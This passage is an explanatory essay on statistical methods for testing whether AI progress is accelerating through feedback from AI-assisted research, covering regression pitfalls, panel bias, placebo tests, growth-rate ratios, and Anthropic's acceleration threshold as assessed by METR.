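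Allowing for drift makes explosive growth harder to detect. In simulations by Phillips and colleagues with 100 observations and a bubble lasting a tenth of the sample, the share of bubbles the test detected fell from 51% to 13% as the assumed drift increased. Ignoring real drift leads to false alarms. In one set of simulations by Caravello and colleagues, dividends grew at a varying rate and there was no bubble, yet a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8% of the time with 100 observations and 27% with 800.

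A curved trend can also look explosive. If successive models score 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the gains are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each gain is 2 points larger than the last, perhaps because a company adds the same number of researchers every year. Regressing the gains on the starting scores gives a slope of 0.46 and explains 92% of the variation in gains, though nothing compounds. *Bubble testing under polynomial trends* (Wang and Yu, 2023) shows that the usual tests tend to give an explosive result for series of this kind. *A new test for unit roots with a partial quadratic trend* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a series with a partly quadratic trend as extremely similar to a bubble.

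Wang and Yu's remedy is to add the previous change as a predictor. In the example, each gain is the previous one plus 2, so the previous change predicts every gain exactly and the slope on the starting score falls to zero. The AI record can hardly support the extra coefficient, because the first window has no previous change and would have to be dropped, leaving six windows from which to estimate three numbers.

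### Monthly starts do not make more data

Starting a one-year window every month also adds rows, giving 31 windows instead of three between March 2023 and September 2026. But neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 months, and a single release such as o1-mini raises the gain in up to 12 windows.

Treating the 31 windows as independent makes the standard error too small, by a factor of up to about 3.5 (the square root of 12). The usual remedy is the Newey–West correction, which estimates how strongly the errors of nearby windows are correlated and enlarges the standard error to match. The correction gives less weight to correlations between windows that are further apart, which keeps the estimated variance from turning negative. With one-year windows and monthly starts, even if the true correlations were known, the correction would increase the variance only about 8-fold instead of the necessary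 12-fold, leaving the standard error 18% too small.

The correction also has to estimate those correlations from only three and a half years of data. Fitting the line minimizes its distance from the data, so the remaining errors look less persistent than they are. Such corrections need many separate stretches of data to work well.

One advantage of overlapping windows is that they average over all possible starting months, so the slope doesn't depend on whether o1-mini arrived just before or just after a boundary. It would be reasonable to estimate the slope from overlapping windows, as long as the method for estimating its uncertainty treats the record as three or four years of history rather than 31 independent experiments.

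### How many windows would be enough?

If the starting scores are evenly spaced d points apart, the standard error of the slope for n windows is

s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where s is the typical distance of a gain from the line. For gains of about 8 points per half-year and an s of 1.65 points, 13 windows give a standard error of 0.015. The regression would then have about an 84% chance of detecting a true slope of 0.05, where detecting means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With 12 windows the chance is 74%, so 13 is the smallest number that gives at least 80%.

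A slope of 0.05 is worth detecting because it means the pace of progress doubles about every seven years. Thirteen half-years starting in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, will end in March 2031.

The estimate of 1.65 points is close to the typical error in the five windows since March 2024. Over all seven windows, the typical error is 3.7 points, and much more data would be necessary:

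| Half-year windows | Length of record | Smallest slope with an 80% chance of detection, s = 1.65 | The same, s = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 years | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5 years | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 6.5 years | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 10.5 years | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Each extra window adds an observation and widens the range of starting scores, so doubling the number of windows cuts the standard error to about a third. However, this calculation assumes that the same straight line holds throughout, and over ten years of AI research it probably won't.

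Weak tests also produce inflated estimates when they do detect an effect. With seven evenly spaced windows and the smaller error, the test has less than a one in five chance of detecting a true slope of 0.05. The confidence interval would exclude zero only if the estimate were above 0.10. Anyone who published the result only when it was statistically significant would therefore report at least twice the true slope.

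### Influential windows and the choice of specification

One simple check is to leave out each of the seven windows in turn and refit the line. The slope stays positive every time, ranging from 0.12 without the first window of GPT-4's lead to 0.28 without the window in which o1-mini arrived. But GPT-4's lead covers two windows, and the positive slope disappears only if we drop both. The check should therefore leave out whole episodes, such as one company's long lead or the arrival of a new kind of model.

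The most recent window affects the slope more than any other because it starts from the highest score. One extra point of gain in that window raises the slope by 0.02, while an extra point in the window that started with o1-mini hardly changes it. Each new flagship model will add data at this same end of the line, so it could change the result noticeably.

Analysts also have many choices to make. Six half-year calendars, three starting points for the record, three window lengths and two ways of treating the time between releases give 108 possible regressions, even with a single measure of capability. These regressions aren't independent, so we can't simply expect 5% of them to give a false positive, but an analyst who wants a particular answer will probably find a regression that gives it.

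In the last four windows of the March and September calendar, for example, the slope is 2.93 times its standard error. A two-sided test, which checks for a slope in either direction, requires 4.30, so the result is not significant. A one-sided test, which checks only for a positive slope, requires 2.92, so the result is barely significant. The one-sided test is legitimate only if it is chosen before seeing the data.

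Research on bubbles has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers who date bubbles using Phillips and colleagues' method test each date in turn, often at the 5% level. Caravello and colleagues found that this detected at least one bubble in more than 70% of simulated series that had none. They recommend setting the threshold by simulation, so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole series stays at the intended level. The same approach works for a search through 108 regressions. One can simulate records without compounding, run the entire search on each, and count how often the best result is at least as strong as the best result from the real data.

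### Tests that suit a small record

With non-overlapping windows, a *permutation test* doesn't rely on large-sample theory. It assumes that gains don't depend on starting capability, so every order of the gains was equally likely. The test puts the observed gains in every order, rebuilds the scores each time and recalculates the slope. The share of orders with a slope at least as high as the real one is the probability of getting such a result by chance. This probability is exact if the gains in different windows are independent and come from the same distribution.

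The last four gains of the March and September calendar can occur in 24 orders. Only one gives a higher slope than the real order, so the probability that a random order gives a slope at least as high as the real one is 2 in 24, or about 8%. In Epoch AI's July edition of the scores, each gain was larger than the last, which lowers the probability to 1 in 24, or about 4%. For the three September years, the fit is almost perfect but the probability is still 1 in 6, because three gains have only six possible orders. Three windows can therefore never give a significant result in this test.

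An analyst can also combine the data with a *prior*, a judgment made beforehand about which slopes are plausible. A slope of 0.2 per half-year would double the pace of progress in under two years, so it might be reasonable to expect a slope between −0.2 and 0.2 with 95% probability. Combining that prior with the seven-window estimate gives a slope of about 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and a roughly 84% probability that the slope is positive. A prior three times as wide gives a slope of 0.15 and a 92% probability. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior, so analysts who use one should report results for several.

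Fixing the method before the data arrive is the best protection against choosing a convenient result. The analyst would publish the capability measure, the boundary dates, the first window, the treatment of revised scores and the test, then apply them to windows that haven't closed. The line through all seven windows predicts a gain of 11.0 points between September 2026 and March 2027, while the line through the last five predicts 7.6. But the 95% range for the first prediction runs from no gain to about 24 points, so the next window is very unlikely to settle the matter.

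## Separating feedback from everything else that grew

More windows would narrow the confidence interval around the slope, but they wouldn't identify its cause. While models were improving, companies were also hiring, buying chips, raising money and changing how they trained models. Any of these could have made gains larger in later windows, which also started with better models.

Anthropic's safety policy faces the same difficulty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

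### Capability and the calendar

Starting capability rose so steadily over the last four half-year windows that numbering the windows from 1 to 4 gives almost the same information. The correlation between starting capability and window number is 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Window number alone explains 86% of the variation in the four gains, and starting capability alone explains 81%. Over all seven windows, the correlation is 0.96, and window number explains 55% of the variation while starting capability explains 32%. Anything else that grew steadily over the same period would predict the gains about as well as starting capability does.

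With time as a second predictor, the slope can be estimated only from the scores' small departures from a straight line over time. The standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the predictors. When ρ is 0.997, the factor is about 13, so if the gains scattered as much as before, the standard error for the last four windows would rise from 0.038 to about 0.5. Fitting three numbers to four windows leaves only one spare observation, so the 95% confidence interval would extend 12.7 standard errors each way, or more than six points of gain per point of starting capability, when a slope of 0.2 would already be dramatic.

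### How a missing variable gets into the slope

Leaving the other predictor out gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose the true relationship is

gain = a + b × starting capability + c × Z + error

where Z is something else that affects progress, such as research spending. If the regression omits Z, then on average

estimated slope = b + c × d

Here d is the slope from regressing Z on starting capability, or the average increase in Z per extra point of starting capability. Economists call c × d *omitted-variable bias*. It is positive if Z speeds up progress and grew as the models improved.

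In the following invented history, every billion dollars of research spending brings half a point of progress and existing models contribute nothing.

| Window | Research spending | Starting capability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 130 | 5 |
| 2 | $12 billion | 135 | 6 |
| 3 | $14 billion | 141 | 7 |
| 4 | $16 billion | 148 | 8 |

The true b is zero, c is 0.5 and d is about 0.33, so the regression gives a slope of about 0.17. The slope from the seven real windows was 0.18.

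The example assumes that each extra dollar buys the same amount of progress. In the growth model, each doubling of inputs produces the same amount of progress, so inputs can create a lasting positive slope only if their growth rate rises. The relevant figures are therefore changes in the growth rates of compute and staff.

### What else grew

The first three rows of the table give estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the industry's main inputs. The fourth uses figures from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. The last comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and leaves out Google's Gemini.

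| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4- to 5-fold a year | Since 2010 |
| World stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | Estimate from 2026 |
| Staff at leading developers | 2- to 3-fold a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs | 3.8-fold | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2-fold, 4.7-fold, 8-fold a year | 2024, 2025, early 2026 |

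Only the revenue row shows growth speeding up. The other rows each give an average over a period or a single comparison, so they can't show whether the pace changed.

Cunningham and colleagues count each 2.7-fold increase in training compute as 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, the growth in training compute would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. Better algorithms would add another 7.1 under the calibration, for a total of 16 to 18. The record rose by about 15 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, which is fairly close, but Epoch AI's trend line for earlier models rises by only 6 a year. Either the best models' training compute grew unevenly, or the conversion from compute to points doesn't work for both periods.

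We can avoid the collinearity by taking the effect of training compute from other studies and subtracting it from each gain, instead of estimating it from four windows. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, we would subtract 4.9 points from every half-year gain, and the slope for the last four windows would stay at 0.11. If its growth rose from fourfold to sixfold a year over those windows, the slope would drop to about 0.05. Growth would have had to rise from 4.5-fold to about 9.5-fold a year to explain the whole rise in gains from 6.0 to 8.5 points. Public figures since 2024 are too poor to rule out the rise from fourfold to sixfold. The Indian Express reported that METR, which saw internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up.

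Even perfect figures for the compute used to train released models would miss most of the compute that companies use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a released model. If experimental compute grew faster than training compute, researchers could have tested more ideas per model without anyone outside the companies knowing.

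The move to reasoning models is a different kind of rival explanation, because it was a change in method. Companies began training models with large-scale reinforcement learning in late 2024, and the ECI record began rising more than twice as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 data, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

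That prediction follows from the limit on total compute. If a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total compute grows fourfold a year, it can increase reinforcement learning tenfold a year for about five years before reinforcement learning uses all of it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Gains would be unusually large during those years and smaller afterwards, whether or not existing models helped. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when the reported doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

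Compute and better methods are also hard to separate because some methods only help at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only for large models. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past algorithmic progress depended on large-scale compute, although this estimate is based on a literature review and one small model.

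If he is roughly right, controlling for compute can also remove some of the feedback. Suppose an AI system finds a new design that works only on a larger cluster of chips. If the company builds the cluster and the next model is much better, the regression attributes the improvement to the chips.

### Feedback through research and feedback through revenue

Existing models can speed up the building of later ones by making researchers more productive, or by earning money that the company spends on more chips. Both are feedback in the broad sense, but only the first could continue with a fixed stock of chips.

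Cunningham and colleagues call the second route an economic feedback loop and consider it self-evident that such effects already exist inside AI companies. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. As a share of revenue, those costs fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so the company could pay for far more of its computing from sales.

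By a rough calculation, if training compute grew in proportion to the money available, a one-point rise in the ECI would have to bring in about 15% more money for this loop to sustain itself. The threshold is the same as for the research loop because both calculations use the figure of 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in compute. The ECI record rose by about 16 points between March 2025 and March 2026. Over roughly that time, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 18% per point and its spending on compute by about 9% per point.

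Both figures probably overstate the effect of better models. Customers would have bought more of the existing models as they learned to use them, and Anthropic took some of its growth from competitors. New data centres take time to build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

Much of the money for compute also arrived before the revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses far exceeded its revenue over the past three years, and that it has committed to spend more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade. Investors paid for the chips because they expected better models. Such funding makes compute and capability rise together even if current models contribute nothing to either.

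Controlling for compute removes the revenue route. If compute grew equally in two windows, the gain in one can't be larger because revenue from better models bought extra chips. The remaining slope reflects the research route and any other causes the regression omits. Without the control, the slope mixes both routes with the growth in compute that would have happened anyway.

The research route also works partly through compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute because it has more ideas to test. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company responds by also doubling its research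 compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.

Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra compute separately brings AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up below half, compared with METR's tentative 80%. Whether to count it separately depends on the question. The factor of 1.46 is the relevant one for estimating what would happen under a limit on chips. A forecaster who expects no limit needs the factor of 2, but only if the company bought the extra compute because of AI, and it might have bought the same chips anyway.

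### Comparing companies over the same period

Another weakness of the frontier record is that it switches between companies. Suppose company A starts at 150 and gains 5 points every half-year, while B starts at 140 and gains 8. B takes the lead during the fourth window. The record's gains over five windows are then 5, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and regressing them on starting capability gives a slope of 0.15, although neither company sped up. Todd notes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

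Following each company separately solves this problem and also offers a way round the calendar. The regression becomes

gain = company constant + period effect + b × company's own starting capability + error

The period effect is a number that all companies share in a given window. It absorbs cheaper chips, newly published methods and anything else that raises every company's gain equally. Suppose company A goes from 150 to 158 in one half-year and company B goes from 144 to 150. A started 6 points higher and gained 2 points more, which suggests a slope of 0.33. If some common cause had added 3 points to each gain, the slope would be the same.

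Companies differ enough to make this worthwhile. Josephson gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's run for a Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But companies also learn from one another, which can reverse the sign of the slope.

A lagging company can read the leader's papers, hire its staff or train on its models' answers. Suppose such copying closes a fifth of each company's gap to the leader every half-year. The period effect absorbs the leader's score, which is the same for every company. Copying therefore subtracts 0.2 from the slope, so a true slope of 0.1 would appear as −0.1. This resembles the evidence that poor countries catch up with rich ones, but here the catching up may be real.

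Companies also use each other's models. Anyone can pay for the best model on the market, so it helps research at every company by a similar amount, and the period effect absorbs that help. If two thirds of the help comes from models that all companies can use, the estimated slope is only a third of the true one, and if all of it does, the estimate is zero no matter how strong the feedback is.

Unreleased models are the exception because only their developer can use them. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three such models at Anthropic that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff using the best internal model reported about twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, but they suggest that a company's own models give it some advantage. The panel should therefore measure starting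 capability by the best internal model, which in practice requires data like Anthropic's AECI from several companies.

Growth specific to one company biases the slope upwards. If the company with the best models attracts the most money and its compute therefore grows faster, the period effect doesn't remove the difference.

The company constants are meant to account for permanent differences, such as better management. Without them, a steadily faster company would look like evidence of compounding. For example, suppose companies A and B both start at 140, and A gains 8 points in each of three windows while B gains 6. A then starts the second window 2 points ahead and the third 4 points ahead. A regression with period effects but no company constants gives a slope of 0.6, although A is ahead only because it was always faster. Adding the constants correctly gives a slope of zero.

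But in a short panel the constants introduce an error of their own, known as *Nickell bias* after the economist Stephen Nickell, who analysed it in 1981. Two companies that differ only in luck are enough to show it:

| Company | Start of window 1 | Gain | Start of window 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky at first | 140 | 10 | 150 | 6 |
| Unlucky at first | 140 | 2 | 142 | 6 |

The lucky company's starting score goes from average to 4 points above average, while its gain goes from 4 points above average to average. The unlucky company's starting score goes from average to 4 points below, while its gain goes from 4 points below to average. Relative to average, each company gains less in the period when it starts higher, so the regression gives a slope of −1 even though luck explains all the differences. Without the company constants, it would correctly give a slope of zero.

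The bias arises because an unusually high or low gain affects every later starting score, and so affects the company average that the regression uses for comparison. If the true slope is zero and companies differ only through independent luck, the estimated slope from many companies with n windows each approaches −3/(n + 1), which is −0.6 for four windows and about −0.38 for seven. Only longer records shrink the bias, so adding companies doesn't help.

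Economists have corrections that replace recent scores with older ones, but they were designed for panels of hundreds of firms or people, and the AI industry has perhaps half a dozen leading developers. A more realistic approach is to run the regression with and without company constants. If permanent differences and Nickell bias were the only problems, the true slope would lie between the two estimates. But copying and shared models could make both estimates too low.

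### The nearest existing panel

No published panel seems to contain both capability gains and research inputs. The closest is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu use it to study how easily researchers can substitute for compute, which determines whether help from AI could keep speeding up research when chips are scarce.

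The measure is the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, and a company with many artificial researchers could do without more chips. If it is below 1, more of either is of limited use without more of the other, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

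Whitfill and Wu ran two versions of the regression, which differed by one predictor and led to opposite conclusions. The first used research compute directly and gave an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that compute is easy to replace. The second added training compute as a predictor, to allow for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow. The elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that compute is irreplaceable.

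The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every company and year. The assumption is especially problematic in the second version because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is partly why the regression explains 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming a constant number of large experiments, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this number changed.

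The panel also has a constant for each company but no period effects. Compute became cheaper for all four companies at the same time. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a shared trend, as in the frontier record. With only four companies, the standard errors are also unreliable.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. This is true of the second version, where the elasticity stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. In the first version it ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and the 0.89 came from calculating the price of compute differently. Because 0.89 is slightly below the dividing line of 1, the case for easy replacement is weaker than it appears from the headline figure.

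Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, have since called the findings inconclusive. They would prefer that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Newer arguments rely on METR's study of Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the company roughly doubled its pace through extra research labour without running short of compute, and that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though he thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Tadepalli's argument weakens the case against those claims, because if research compute grew along with labour, the doubling doesn't show what labour can achieve alone. His formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates,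 but he says his conclusion doesn't depend on that value.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test runs the same regression in cases where help from existing models is impossible or very unlikely. A positive slope there would have to come from something other than that help.

| Where to run the regression | Expected result if models speed up research | Expected result if progress is general |
|---|---|---|
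| Years before models could help with research | No positive slope before they could help, a higher slope afterwards | About the same slope in both periods |
| A skill that is irrelevant to AI research, as the predictor | No effect once research skill is held fixed | Predicts gains about as well as research skill |
| Technologies that don't help to build themselves | Slopes near zero, and clearly lower than AI's | Slopes often as high as AI's |

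For the first test, we need a date when models began to help. Whitfill and Wu think it very defensible to assume that AI did no research work up to 2023, and call 2024 borderline. As of February 2025, studies still hadn't shown that AI made software engineers faster, so the four windows up to March 2025 can serve as the placebo period. The slope is 0.27 (standard error 0.64) for those four windows and 0.07 (standard error 0.05) for the three windows since then.

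If feedback had become important, the slope should have risen, but it fell. However, the first estimate is so uncertain that the comparison is nearly worthless, because GPT-4's year in the lead and the arrival of reasoning models both fall in the placebo period. A longer history would help more than extra recent windows. The ECI is too uncertain before 2023, but researchers could use algorithmic efficiency, which they have measured back to 2019 for models that match GPT-2.

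The second test replaces starting capability with the starting level of a skill that can't help researchers, such as generating realistic speech. In the frontier record this skill would probably predict the gains well, because it has also improved over time. The test therefore needs both skills in the same regression, and companies that are good at one but not the other. If a company's lead in speech predicts its later gains as well as its lead in coding does, money or management is a better explanation than feedback.

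Unreleased models allow a sharper test, because Anthropic's staff can use Anthropic's unreleased models and OpenAI's staff can't. If the scores of those models predict Anthropic's next gains but not OpenAI's, feedback becomes more plausible. If they predict both equally well, they probably just reflect the progress of the whole field.

The third test needs a scale on which steady progress gives a slope of zero, such as the logarithm of cost. DNA sequencing shows why the test is useful. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell roughly in line with the cost of computing until 2007, then much faster as laboratories adopted machines that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. A regression on data ending a few years later would show larger gains from better starting points, even though sequencing machines don't design their successors. The new method caused the acceleration, and reinforcement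 learning may have had the same effect in AI.

Comparing AI with one other technology would provide little evidence, so the comparison should include many, chosen before anyone looks at their slopes. If a fifth of them had slopes as high as AI's over a record of similar length, AI's slope would be unremarkable. Computer chips would be a poor choice because engineers have used computers to design them for decades.

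## Comparing growth rates before and after a date

Most published claims that AI progress has sped up are based on a simpler comparison than the regression. An analyst picks a date, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get a *growth-rate ratio*. If a company's best score rose by 10 points a year before the date and 15 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.5.

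The method suits a short record because it needs only two growth rates, whereas the regression needs enough windows to show how the growth rate varies with starting capability. But it doesn't account for starting capability, so a ratio above 1 shows only that later progress was faster.

### Three histories with the same ratio

If better models keep making the next gain larger, the pace should rise a little in every window. A new training method might raise the pace once and leave it there. An unusually large model could add many points in a single release without changing the pace. Each invented history below starts from a score of 100 and covers four half-years before a chosen date and four after it.

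| History | Gains before the date | Gains after the date | Ratio | Slope of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 3.0, 3.6, 4.3, 5.1 | 6.1, 7.2, 8.6, 10.2 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Step in the pace | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Single jump | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | −0.03 |

The ratio here, total gain after the date divided by total gain before it, is 2 in every row. Using fitted lines would lower it only slightly in the last row, to 1.8. The regression handles the jump better, but eight real windows are too few to distinguish a slope of 0.13 from one of 0.19.

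Moving the date is more informative. With the gradual rise, the ratio stays close to 2 wherever the date falls. With the step, it drops to about 1.7 if the date is two windows too early and 1.5 if it is two windows too late. With the single jump, moving the date one window later lowers the ratio to about 0.6, because the jump then counts as progress before the date. Analysts should therefore report the ratio for every plausible date. Real scores, however, are noisy enough to make these patterns harder to see.

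Even a clear pattern wouldn't identify the cause. AI would cause a step in the growth rate if coding agents became useful within a month or two and then stopped improving. Hiring that sped up year after year could cause a gradual rise even if AI had no effect.

### Choosing the date after seeing the scores

Suppose a company gains either 5 or 10 points in each of eight half-years, decided by a coin toss, so the underlying pace never changes. If an analyst commits in advance to splitting the record in the middle, the average gain in the later half will be at least 1.5 times that in the earlier half in about 6% of such histories. If the analyst can look at the scores first and choose any date with at least two half-years on each side, the chance of finding a ratio that large rises to about 25%.

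An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance, so it is too narrow when the analyst chose the date because the trend in scores changed there. Simulating score records that grow at a constant rate can correct for this, as it can for a search through many regressions. It is better to choose the date based on something other than the scores, such as when a company gave its researchers a new coding agent.

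### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The later pace was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 8. Epoch AI's September 2026 update put the pace at 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 since, a ratio of 2.3, up from 1.9. The ratio rose because the estimate of the earlier pace fell by more than the estimate of the later one. The estimate of the earlier pace relies on scores from 2023 and early 2024, which are sparse and uncertain.

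Both estimates are of a single speed-up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures in its longer comparison and concluded that reasoning models drove it.

The same data show little sign of a second speed-up in 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record rose at about 16 points a year, or 1.1 times the trend for reasoning models. This record could still hide a large acceleration at one company if that company was behind the leader for part of the time.

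METR's time horizons also show a speed-up. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because these periods overlap, a single break in the trend can produce the same pattern as steady acceleration.

For example, suppose horizons doubled once a year until the end of 2023 and three times a year in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time through 2025 would be about 7.6 months measured from the start of 2019, 5.1 months from the start of 2023 and 4 months from the start of 2024. The averages fall gradually even though the pace changed only once, because each later start leaves out more of the slow years.

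The comparison should use separate periods, as *METR Time Horizons* does with its estimates of threefold growth a year before 2024 and tenfold growth a year since. Growth rose from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, making it 2.1 times as fast. Dividing ten by three doesn't give this ratio, because speed here is measured in doublings a year.

METR's March 2026 correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. This matters little for the comparison, because a cut of a fifth is about a third of a doubling, and horizons had doubled nearly eight times since the start of 2024.

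### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic applies the same method to its own models in its *system cards*, the technical documents it publishes with new models. It measures capability with the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fitted a straight line, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year, to the eight models that had held Anthropic's top score up to Claude Opus 4.6.

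Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which is five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it didn't affect the company's growth-rate ratio.

Todd read the chart in that system card as showing about six months of progress in two, three times the previous pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a larger estimate. Both estimates depend on a single release, and Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost customers about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger.

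Forecasting AI Futures adds that Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models above the Opus line. If its compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, progress could slow again once compute returned to that trend. The article also notes that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI relative to Epoch's independent tests.

A ratio based on a single jump shrinks as time passes. Suppose Anthropic kept gaining 13.6 points a year and Mythos added a one-time gain of 5.8 points. Half a year after the chosen date, the company would have gained 12.6 points instead of 6.8, a ratio of 1.9. After a year the ratio would be 1.4, and after two years 1.2. Models released after Mythos are therefore the best evidence on whether the pace itself has changed.

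### Anthropic's ratios and its threshold

Anthropic's early assessments of AI-driven acceleration relied heavily on asking staff how useful the models were. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

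According to Todd, Anthropic calculated that the fourfold productivity gain staff reported with Mythos Preview, even if real, would less than double the overall pace of progress, and so fall short of the company's threshold.

By August the margin had become small. Benzinga (2026), reporting on that month's risk assessment, said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though in the company's view not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further improvement.

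According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

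Anthropic also reported figures for the speed-up in later system cards. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, and about 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR reported a figure of 1.9 in November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer, unreleased models in its data.

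If Mythos had been only a one-time jump, the ratio should have shrunk as Anthropic added newer models, so the ratio's rise is some evidence for a lasting change in pace. But the estimates share most of their data, and the total increase is small compared with the uncertainty in any one estimate.

None of these figures is enough by itself to show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because they use different baselines. The August judgement compared the current pace with the pace the company would manage without AI, while a growth-rate ratio compares it with the company's own past pace, usually averaged over a year or more.

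The policy's standard is the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much, which is harder to meet than the average pace. If that fastest pace was 10% above the average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.7.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the November assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

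### What METR measured inside Anthropic

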